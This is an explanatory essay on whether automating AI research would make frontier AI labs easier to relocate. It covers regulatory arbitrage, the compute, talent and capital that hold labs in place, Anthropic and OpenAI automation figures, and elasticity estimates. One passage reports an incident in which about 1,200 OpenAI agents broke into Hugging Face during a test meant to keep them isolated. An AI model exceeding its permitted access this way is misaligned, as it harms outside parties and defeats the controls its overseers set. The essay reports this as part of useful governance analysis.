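# Would automating AI research make frontier AI labs easier to move?

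## What holds a frontier lab in place, and why automation might change it

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several are based in or near San Francisco, where many of the people they want to hire already live. They also depend on chips, electricity, investors, customers and governments, most of which are hard to move abroad. AI systems have begun to do part of the labs' research. If they come to do most of it, with little human involvement, a lab may need fewer people in any one city and find it easier to shift its work to a country with weaker safety rules. Few authors have addressed this exact question, so an answer has to draw on related subjects, such as the economics of cities and the law of regulatory avoidance, and on a fair amount of inference.

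### Regulatory arbitrage and rules on development

Regulatory arbitrage means avoiding strict rules by moving a company or an activity to a place with weaker ones. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold study a form they call evasion, in which a firm shifts an activity abroad but still hopes to supply customers in the country it left. How hard this is depends on what the firm makes. Large physical assets that a firm cannot split up expose it to the police powers of the state where they stand, while a digital service can reach its customers from almost anywhere. For example, Google scanned the books for Google Books in the United States, where the fair-use doctrine protected it. Europeans could then use the service, although the scanning might have broken copyright law in the EU. Google needed favorable law only where it developed the service.

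Evasion is nonetheless rare, even among digital firms, partly because governments can extend their laws beyond their borders. The EU AI Act, for example, covers providers anywhere in the world if their systems affect the EU market. But Lancieri and colleagues think it is an open question whether EU copyright law applies to training outside the EU, which gives companies a reason to train elsewhere.

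This gap between making a model and selling it matters most for affirmative safety requirements, which make developers show that a system is safe enough before they may proceed. *Affirmative safety* (2024) contrasts these with the usual approach, which lets developers proceed if there is no clear evidence of danger. *Taking control* (2023) would apply the requirement very early, prohibiting development above a set amount of computing power unless the developer has positive evidence of safety. It follows the model of nuclear regulation, where a reactor's builder must show that the added cancer risk for people nearby stays under a fixed limit. It concedes that AI experts do not yet know how to show anything comparable for AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) asks developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and counts training and fine-tuning as development.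 *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise puts the burden of proof on the developer.

A rule of this kind delays a lab and takes up staff time before the lab has anything to sell, and the lab may be refused permission. A rival that trains in another country avoids all this, and it can still sell the finished product to the same customers unless the law also makes the sale depend on how the developer trained the model. This is an inference from the Google Books case, and it concerns a possible future, because labs have little reason yet to move to escape regulation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills up to June 2026 with rules abroad, found that the most demanding bills had failed and that modest ones close to existing industry practice had become law.

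Labs can also hold a product back, which is easier than moving. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* documents such cases but finds no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any of them. However, the Act's provisions on general-purpose models had been in force for only ten months of the period the paper covers.

### Moving the company, moving the work, and threatening to move

Talk of labs "leaving" runs together three things that have very different costs.

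Relocating a frontier lab means moving its leadership, staff, money, models and computing out of the country. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* explains that a partial move would fail because a company that still rented computing from American cloud providers would remain within reach of American orders. Changing a company's legal seat is a much smaller step. Tesla and SpaceX, for example, reincorporated in Texas without having to move their factories.

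In workload relocation, the company stays where it is but runs some of its training, experiments or automated research in another country. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of ways around the EU AI Act, touches on the same distinction when it mentions that developers might move either themselves or their systems and models. Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* advises US allies to gradually win a sizeable minority of American developers' compute and business rather than try to lure a whole company.

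A lab can easily threaten to move, and the threat can change a law even if the lab stays, provided that legislators believe it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. It also quotes the company's submission to a British consultation on copyright, in which OpenAI described firms making "strategic decisions on where to train models". Redwood Research thinks American labs can no longer bargain this way, since the government could stop them from leaving. That holds for moving the company, but a threat to train the next model abroad is easier to carry out and so easier to believe. Automation could make that threat more believable still.

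### The anchors

An anchor is anything that makes it costly for a lab to move its work to another jurisdiction. Six of them matter here.

- Researchers: In the San Francisco Bay Area 26% of tech workers have specialist AI skills, the highest share that the property firm CBRE found in any market in the United States and Canada. A lab that leaves has to persuade its staff to come along or hire replacements where there are fewer to choose from.
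- Chips: OpenAI ended 2025 with computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and like Anthropic it rents nearly all of its hardware. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute, the chips and data centre capacity that AI runs on, at the end of that year, according to Epoch AI.
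- Power and sites: A large data centre needs land, permits and a great deal of electricity, and a lab cannot ship any of these. The record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so a country that wants to host frontier work has to keep building.
- Capital: America's biggest technology companies will spend some $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, by the figures of the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A lab that left would have to start its plans for a stock-market listing again, Leicht argues, on an exchange with less money to offer.
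- Customers: A lab that gives up a large market, or a government's contracts, loses revenue that helps to pay for its compute. If it moves and goes on selling there, it still has to follow that market's product rules and so gains less from the move.
- State control: A government can forbid the export of chips and models or freeze the money that a move requires, which the American president could do without asking Congress. It can also steer what its labs buy: after Washington approved limited exports of the H200 chip, Beijing discouraged Chinese labs from buying it, Lawfare reports.

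Nearly all of these hold at once in the United States. The country controls about 75% of frontier AI compute, compared with 15% for China and under 5% for the EU, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's summary that draws on Epoch AI's data. *Unicorn Market Cap 2026* (Gil, 2026), an investor's count, places 91% of the market value of the world's private AI companies within an hour of San Francisco. However, staff and chips do not have to be in the same city. SpaceX's Colossus 2, one of the largest AI data centres, is in Tennessee.

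### Why researchers cluster, and what a copied researcher would need

A talent cluster is a city or region where many AI researchers live and work near one another. Duranton and Puga (2003), in *Micro-foundations of Urban Agglomeration Economies*, sort the economic reasons for such places into sharing, matching and learning. Firms in a cluster share suppliers, investors and facilities that no single firm could keep busy. Matching means that a lab can find an expert in a narrow part of training sooner, and the expert can change employers without moving home, which makes it less risky to specialise so narrowly. Learning is what people pick up from one another, often without planning to.

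There is good evidence that people learn from each other by meeting in person. In *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, Atkin, Chen and Popov compared meetings between workers of different Silicon Valley firms with citations among those firms. Firms may arrange meetings with the people they want to learn from, so a correlation alone wouldn't show that the meetings caused the learning. The economists therefore used meetings between workers of adjacent firms in unconnected industries as a source of chance variation, and still found substantial returns. In *Are Cities Losing Innovation Advantages?*, Gaetani, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that dense places' lead in producing novel inventions shrank by 18.5% to 22.9% during the pandemic, in 2020 and 2021, and that a drop in local contact can account for a significant portion of the decline.

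One study of AI fits this picture less well. In *Is Distance from Innovation a Barrier to the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence?*, Hunt, Cockburn and Bessen (2024) tracked American job advertisements from 2007 to 2019. For every additional 200 km between a local labour market and the nearest hotspot of AI research, growth in the share of jobs asking for AI skills was 17% lower. Travel times and time zones made no difference after controlling for distance, so difficulty in meeting or collaborating does not seem to be the cause. State borders accounted for a fifth of the effect, possibly because Americans are reluctant to leave their home state, which keeps their knowledge there. The data end before today's labs grew large, and they measure vacancies rather than discoveries. Still, they suggest that people's reluctance to move explains part of a cluster's apparent pull.

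An AI researcher has no home to keep it in one place. None of these studies looked at AI workers, so the other differences have to be inferred. Matching would hardly matter, because a lab with one good AI researcher could run as many copies as its chips allow, without having to search for them or worry that a neighbour would hire them away. Sharing would still matter to the company, which needs investors and suppliers wherever its AI researchers run. Learning within a firm already works well over distance. *Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters* reports that 80.7% of American inventors work for firms that also have inventors in other clusters, and that such firms can pass knowledge along by email, memo or video call. An AI researcher with access to a lab's code, results and messages would have all of that in any data centre. It would miss the talk between firms, such as news that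 a rival has dropped an approach. The results of Atkin and colleagues suggest that this talk is valuable, and a lab hears it through people.

### The claim that AI labour can move

The argument for looser ties comes from Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice*, which asks whether AI will do for cognitive labour what shipping containers did for manufacturing. It starts with company law and tax, where countries and states compete in a race to the bottom for firms that can easily choose their jurisdiction, and those firms gain power. This choice is currently limited because companies have headquarters, managers and shareholders in particular places. The essay argues that as AI agents produce more of the economy's output, a greater share of labour "can hop between datacentres", free of the practical needs and preferences that keep people where they are. Firms will then choose where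 to operate by comparing how much inference compute a market has (the compute that runs trained models, including models that work as researchers), how friendly its regulation is, and what electricity costs.

The main example in the Inference Magazine essay is science. Once AI can form hypotheses, design experiments and interpret data as well as the best humans, talented scientists at elite universities would no longer determine how fast science advances. People would still do the physical work, perhaps with an AI coaching them through a headset. The essay acknowledges that knowledge of how to run a process will at first stay in the institutions that have it, that universities own specialised equipment, and that building a new laboratory elsewhere is inconvenient. It presents the argument as a general trend, not a narrow prediction about science in the near future.

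The essay is about companies in general, with Europe's prospects in mind, and its reservations apply differently to a frontier lab. AI research needs hardly any bench work because its experiments run on computers, which supports the claim. But those computers are themselves specialised equipment, and they are scarcer than microscopes. Leicht calls frontier developers "fairly thin wrappers around available compute" and points out that Europe's public stock of AI chips is roughly 57,000, while a single Amazon project was bringing around a million online for Anthropic. AI labour can move only to a data centre with room for it. Much of a lab's know-how about failed training runs is in logs that a model can read, and some is in people's heads. Nobody outside the labs can say how much is in each.

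### The claim that automation tightens the hold

There is an equally strong argument that automation would make labs harder to move. If AI does nine tenths of a lab's research, the people who do the remaining tenth will choose the questions and decide which results deserve a large training run. Each of their decisions will commit far more compute than it does now, so rivals will compete harder to hire them, and losing even a few of them in a move would badly hurt the lab. They will also have good reason to stay near the companies that want to hire them. This is an inference from the ordinary economic principle that when one input becomes abundant, the scarce input used with it becomes more valuable. The argument fails if AI also takes over these decisions.

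Governments may also become less willing to let a lab leave as it grows more powerful. Redwood Research expects Washington to pay more attention to AI, and thinks even the current level of attention would probably be enough to block a move. The US government has already used export controls in a dispute over Anthropic's safety. One source told Axios (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, 2026) that the controls might have been avoided if there had been an agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards.

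Automation would make more of a lab subject to such controls. Redwood Research grants that the measures it describes probably would not stop individuals from leaving with their own money, and a researcher who leaves takes her expertise with her. But shipping chips abroad counts as an export, and the government could also block the transfer of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The more of a lab's skill resides in weights and data centres, the less of it departing staff can take with them. In the terms of Lancieri and colleagues, AI labour is as easy to copy as any digital good, but it works only inside large, conspicuous physical facilities of the kind that make evasion expensive.

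The two claims may both be right, but about different kinds of move. Automation could make it easier for a lab to run work wherever there are spare chips, but harder for the company to relocate. We can't tell from today's American labs, because everything that holds them in place keeps them in the same country. Cases in which one of these constraints weakened or strengthened while the others stayed the same are more useful.

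Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures on how much research AI now does, and Whitfill and Wu's estimates of how far compute can replace people, bear on the researcher anchor. Bitcoin mining had almost no researchers to lose, so its departure from China shows how an industry behaves when only chips and power hold it in place. Chinese developers who train their models abroad keep their staff at home and use chips elsewhere, so their case separates the pull of chips from the pull of staff. The Gulf states offer electricity, land and money but lack a large local pool of researchers, so they test how much power and sites can attract without one. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tests both state control and capital. The laws of California, New York, Illinois and the EU test the customer anchor, because a lab can escape a rule by moving only if the rule applies to something that moves with it.

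## Anthropic and OpenAI: how much research AI now does

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their own research AI does. These figures bear on how much easier it has become for a lab to leave San Francisco, if the need for researchers is what keeps it there. But each figure measures something different, and the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to whether a lab could manage with fewer people.

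### Code and supervised work at Anthropic

According to Anthropic figures collected in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI's share of the code that the company approves rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

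The code figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. It is the share of lines merged into the company's production code that Anthropic can trace to its model, Claude. The true share is probably higher, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines are in files that software generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

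The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic concedes that this measure of quantity almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, offers a partial explanation, though some colleagues there disagree with his analysis. If engineers used to spend half their time on code, and every finished piece of work needs code and other work in fixed proportions, then cutting coding time to zero would let them finish only twice as much work and so write only twice as much code. An eightfold rise suggests that they now write more code for each result, or take on jobs they would once have skipped. Anthropic has an example of a job that people would have skipped. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of software errors, which the engineer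 in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

The 26% figure is a closer measure of automated research. Chan and colleagues take it from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Favaro and Wright wrote for Anthropic in September 2026, but don't say whether it is a share of tasks, working hours or results. Agents that finish many small jobs could account for a quarter of the tasks but much less of the labour. Even on the most generous reading, people were closely involved in about three quarters of the work in August, at a company where AI was already writing most of the code. But the automated share had risen from 1% five months earlier.

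Tests with a fixed goal measure how well the models do their part of the research. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks the new model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. These speedups depend on how inefficient the original code is, so they do not mean that real training runs have sped up as much.

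In a second experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

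Staff opinion supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) criticized a survey on model use included in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

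### METR's estimate of the speed-up

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews, reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and took no payment.

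They measured how fast Anthropic's models are improving, not how much human labour AI has replaced. They concluded that on well-specified tasks the models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for that lower figure: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

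How much of this is due to AI is harder to say. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and tentatively credits AI with about 80% of it. If the old pace was 1, the present pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 without AI. By this calculation, which is not METR's, AI makes the company about two thirds faster. That is a large effect, but well short of the fourfold gain that researchers reported for their own output. Both figures could be roughly right if people get through their own tasks much faster and then wait for experiments to finish or for colleagues to review their work.

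Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for such acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the results show that Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic first wrote in its filing for a stock-market listing that it might "imminently" cross the threshold. In an amended filing of 10 November, it wrote that it had crossed it, based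 on what it expects from future models. A separate METR paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already passed the company's early warning threshold.

### Success rates and spending at OpenAI

OpenAI's figures come closer to recording what happens when a researcher hands over a job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that results varied a great deal with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of jobs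 that involved writing code to serve models to users.

These are percentages of the tasks that researchers chose to give to an agent, so they don't show that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research. Researchers hold back tasks they expect an agent to fail, which raises the success rate. They also assign harder tasks as the agents improve, which lowers the rate and hides some of the progress.

An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), shows that over the previous six months people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour agent tasks that succeeded. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain. On this evidence, the company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human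 direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

The same report counts 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work in OpenAI's research organisation as of mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. The ratio doesn't show that agents do as much as three extra researchers would for each human one, because time an agent spends on a dead end counts the same as time it spends solving the problem.

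OpenAI says its median researcher now uses $2,400 worth of AI agents a day, valued at API prices, the list prices that outside customers pay. "Researcher" here covers everyone in the research organisation, including managers and the people who build its infrastructure. The table converts this and three related figures into yearly sums, assuming 250 working days.

| OpenAI research staff | AI use per day | AI use per year |
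|---|---|---|
| Median, mid-August 2026 | over $600 | over $150,000 |
| Median, November report | $2,400 | $600,000 |
| 90th percentile, mid-August 2026 | over $7,000 | over $1.75 million |
| Heaviest users, November report | up to $23,000 | up to $5.75 million |

At list prices, the median researcher's AI use costs $600,000 a year, as much as a second researcher paid that amount, or two fifths of one who costs $1.5 million. The comparison is rough because much of what frontier labs pay their researchers is in shares, whose value changes, and because OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models. Its actual cost is that of running the chips, plus whatever it could have earned by selling the same capacity to customers. Still, for many of its staff, AI has grown within a year from a minor expense to one on the scale of a salary.

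This growth can't continue for long. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, written for Epoch AI, Emberson fits a trend to OpenAI's data. Twelve more doublings would take the median researcher's use from $2,400 a day to nearly $10 million a day. Part of the rise reflects a switch to new tools. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens (the units of text that a model produces) in June 2026 as in November 2025. The company's legal staff generated 13 times as many, though their workload presumably didn't grow thirteenfold.

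The main consequence for the anchors is that each researcher now needs a lot of inference compute. A lab that moved its researchers to a new country would have to find compute for them there or give them remote access to data centres elsewhere. With remote access, researchers can already be in a different jurisdiction from the computers doing the work.

### The work that people still do

Both labs say that people still decide what to work on. At OpenAI, they set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and choose whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI also reports that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens its coding agents produced. This is weak evidence that people make the decisions, because a decision to drop a project may take one sentence even when the project's code runs to thousands of lines.

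To measure judgement more directly, Anthropic collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude only what had happened up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared Claude's choice with the researcher's. It rated the choice of Anthropic's best model as better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. But these choices were easier to improve on because Anthropic had selected moments where the researcher chose badly. In a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. A model like this is useful as a second opinion, but a lab that let it make all such decisions would lose many of its researchers' good choices.

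Anthropic thinks research taste may turn out to be one more skill that models lack for a while and then acquire. It also argues that taste may not matter much, because brilliant ideas are rare and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Chan and colleagues cite some support for the first point, a study in which AI could sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas would work. As evidence against it, they mention that OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some of the company's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Models also fell short in a November 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that lead its capabilities index, real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

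Supervision takes up more time as agents produce more. At Anthropic, human code review has become a bottleneck, and AI now does some of the reviewing. The company found in a retrospective analysis that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. Staff also come up with more ideas and tools than Anthropic can pursue, so somebody has to choose among them.

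People also answer to outsiders for what the lab does. METR's assessment depended on interviews with Anthropic staff, and Anthropic had to decide what to redact. Another example is OpenAI's response to an incident in July 2026, when roughly 1,200 of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test in isolation from one another. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened its controls. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Such rules would give staff more of this work, such as reporting how a lab uses its models internally.

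Some of these jobs tie people to San Francisco more than others. People can review code and supervise agents from anywhere with a secure connection, and a lab whose agents run all night might prefer supervisors in several time zones. Choosing a research direction depends more on location, because it draws on news from rival labs that people pick up in person. Auditors need access to the people who understand the systems, wherever those people are. All of this is inference, since none of the measurements record where researchers worked. If it is right, automation first removes the work that is easier to move, and the work that remains is the kind that benefits most from being near other labs.

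### Have the labs shrunk or spread out?

If AI were already replacing researchers, a lab might employ fewer of them or be willing to hire them in more places. Anthropic's June report and OpenAI's September report are little help in showing whether this is happening, because they do not give either company's headcount, pay or office locations. Most of their measures are per person, such as code per engineer, dollars per researcher and agent-workdays per day of human work. A lab could double or halve its staff without changing any of these ratios.

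One indirect sign is that frontier companies currently employ thousands of researchers, according to Chan and colleagues, so the labs are far from being a handful of people in charge of a data centre. They also estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a single developer's compute could support the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, which suggests how much further AI could replace human researchers. Gil's count of company value near San Francisco shows only where companies are based, and it could stay the same while many of their staff worked elsewhere.

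The clearest change so far is that colleagues seem to ask one another for help less often. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. OpenAI says that attendance fell during 2026 and that one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in one of its main internal channels for technical help also fell, apparently because people now ask an agent. An employee quoted by Anthropic had noticed the same change with some regret, saying that small favours used to create ties between people and that each request to Claude is now "a lost bid for human collaboration".

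Some of what Duranton and Puga call learning used to happen between colleagues and now happens between a researcher and a model. This weakens one reason for a lab to keep its staff in the same building, but it has less effect on the reasons to be in the same city as other labs. A lab could therefore spread its staff over more offices and still want its most senior researchers in the Bay Area.

OpenAI's records also show that research can shift quickly when a new restriction applies to part of it. On 7 August the company found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it required staff to run the model only in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing capacity assigned to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Capacity for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

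OpenAI's case differs from regulatory arbitrage because the company set the rule itself and no chips moved, but the incentive is similar. Idle chips are expensive, so a lab that can't use them for one project will look for another that the rule doesn't cover. If a government restricted certain experiments, a lab with spare capacity abroad would have the same reason to run them there.

If full records showed both labs growing quickly in San Francisco throughout 2026, that would be good evidence that partial automation has not yet made researchers dispensable. It would not establish what full automation would do, because demand for researchers may rise until automation is nearly complete and then fall suddenly.

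Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, each of whom divides the week equally among ten necessary kinds of task. If AI takes over nine of them and there is enough compute to run it, the researchers can spend the whole week on the tenth, and the lab gets ten times as much work done. One more researcher still adds about a thousandth of the total, but the total is ten times larger, so that person is worth about ten times as much to the lab. The lab will want to hire more people and pay them more. Once AI can do the tenth task too, an extra researcher adds very little, and the lab has far less reason to hire anyone or to stay near people it might hire. Until then, headcount would have been a misleading sign of how soon the lab would stop needing more researchers. The example assumes that people and compute cannot replace each other within a task and that the lab can get enough compute. Either assumption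 could be wrong.

Headcount is also misleading for more ordinary reasons. A lab whose sales are growing quickly needs salespeople, lawyers and support staff, and it may open offices abroad to be near its customers while its research stays where it was. It signs leases and makes job offers based on what it expects over several years. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is March 2028, and Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long research projects by the middle of that year. A company that believed these dates would still have good reason to hire researchers in 2026.

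Data on how labs spend their research budgets would be more informative than any count of desks. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring labs to report how they divide these budgets among human staff, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems that do research. If the share spent on staff kept falling while a lab's output grew, that would suggest the lab was becoming less tied to its location. The evidence would be stronger if the lab also reported where its remaining researchers worked and whether the newest ones were in the same place as the rest.

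## Whitfill and Wu's estimates: what losing people or compute would cost

A lab that moved abroad would probably lose some of its researchers, some of its chips, or both. How much each loss would hurt depends on how well the lab could make up for it with more of the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to measure this at frontier labs by estimating the elasticity of substitution between research labour and research compute. They did so to study whether AI that improves its own software could set off runaway progress without any additional chips. Their two estimates contradict each other.

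### The formula and the two estimates

In Whitfill and Wu's model, a lab produces research effort by combining labour with research compute, the part of its computing that it spends on experiments. The formula is

F = [γKʳ + (1 − γ)Lʳ]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

F is research effort, K is research compute, L is labour, γ is the weight given to compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The formula raises each input to the power r, takes the weighted average, and raises the result to the power 1/r. Doubling both inputs doubles the effort. Economists call this a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, because σ stays the same whatever the mix of inputs.

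The elasticity, σ, describes how a lab that minimizes its costs responds to prices. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, the lab raises its compute per researcher by σ percent. The two inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1, so that a lab with plenty of one can manage with little of the other, and complements when σ is below 1. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, for example, adding unlimited researchers to a balanced stock of people and compute could only double the lab's research effort. At zero, the lab needs the two in fixed proportions, and any surplus of either is useless.

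Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They report 27 firm-years (one lab in one year), although the periods they list for the four labs add up to 25. They tested how each lab's ratio of compute to staff changed as pay rose relative to the price of compute. Compute became far cheaper, and the labs increased their compute per employee more than enough to offset the lower price, so pay made up a shrinking share of their combined spending on staff and compute. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which suggests that compute replaces people easily.

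The other estimate counts experiments instead of raw compute. A test on a small model may not show what works on a large one, so researchers may need experiments close in size to the lab's biggest training runs. Whitfill and Wu therefore divided research compute by training compute to get the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can afford. As training runs grew, the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet pay made up a shrinking share of total spending. If labs could easily have used people instead of experiments, that share would have grown. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

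The disagreement is about how much a lab can learn from small experiments. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed, noting that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, but that small experiments may reveal little about what works in ever larger models. Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few changes that have a greater effect at larger scales, which small tests would tend to miss. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that labour can probably replace compute more easily in AI research than estimates from other fields suggest. The researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck, but thought that AI labour could use that compute significantly better by improving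 experiment design, running experiments at smaller scales, or working on improvements that need no large experiments.

### How far to trust the data

Research compute is the least reliable number in the study. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for it, so they estimated it as one third of each lab's training compute, the ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024. According to Epoch AI, the reported sums were $1 billion for research and $3 billion for training. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two. The $1 billion was also a cost spread over several years, so actual research spending in 2024 may have been about $2 billion.

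Later figures differ widely from this ratio. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the runs that produced released models accounted for 9.6% of development compute spending at OpenAI, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. OpenAI therefore spent about nine times as much on this other work as on final runs, rather than a third as much. The gap in actual computation is smaller than the gap in spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

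The method relies on changes over time, so an assumed ratio of research to training compute that is wrong by the same factor every year would not affect the elasticity. But if the true ratio changed, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the one based on experiments could be badly wrong. Fixing research compute at a third of training compute also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments. Training compute then appears on both sides of the equation, and headcount is the only thing left to explain. The near-zero elasticity therefore means only that, for a given amount of training compute, the labs' headcount hardly varied with relative prices, which is a much weaker result than a direct observation that experiments and people must go together.

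The other data also have gaps. The headcounts come from the database PitchBook and don't separate researchers from other staff. Company accounts give wages only for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. For the rest, Whitfill and Wu used job advertisements, salary websites and news reports, and assumed that salary makes up 40% of total pay. They also had to guess part of the mix of chips each lab used. Even with perfect records for the four companies, it would be unclear whether the labs were responding to prices, because a lab that grows very quickly may be limited by how many new hires its managers can train, and it may buy chips to serve customers as well as to do research.

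The finding that compute easily replaces people is also less stable than its standard error suggests. Using only data from 2020 onwards reduces the elasticity from 2.58 to 1.49. Whitfill pointed out a larger problem in an online discussion of the study. Rental prices understate how fast useful compute became cheaper, because better algorithms let a lab get more out of each chip. If the efficiency of algorithms doubles every eight months, the elasticity falls to 0.89, which would make people and compute weak complements. The estimate based on experiments does not change, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs in the same proportion.

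Whitfill and Wu, writing with seven other economists, call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Whitfill also accepts that the elasticity may change over time, which would make data from 2014 to 2024 a poor guide to a lab where AI does most of the research.

### Research labour that runs on chips

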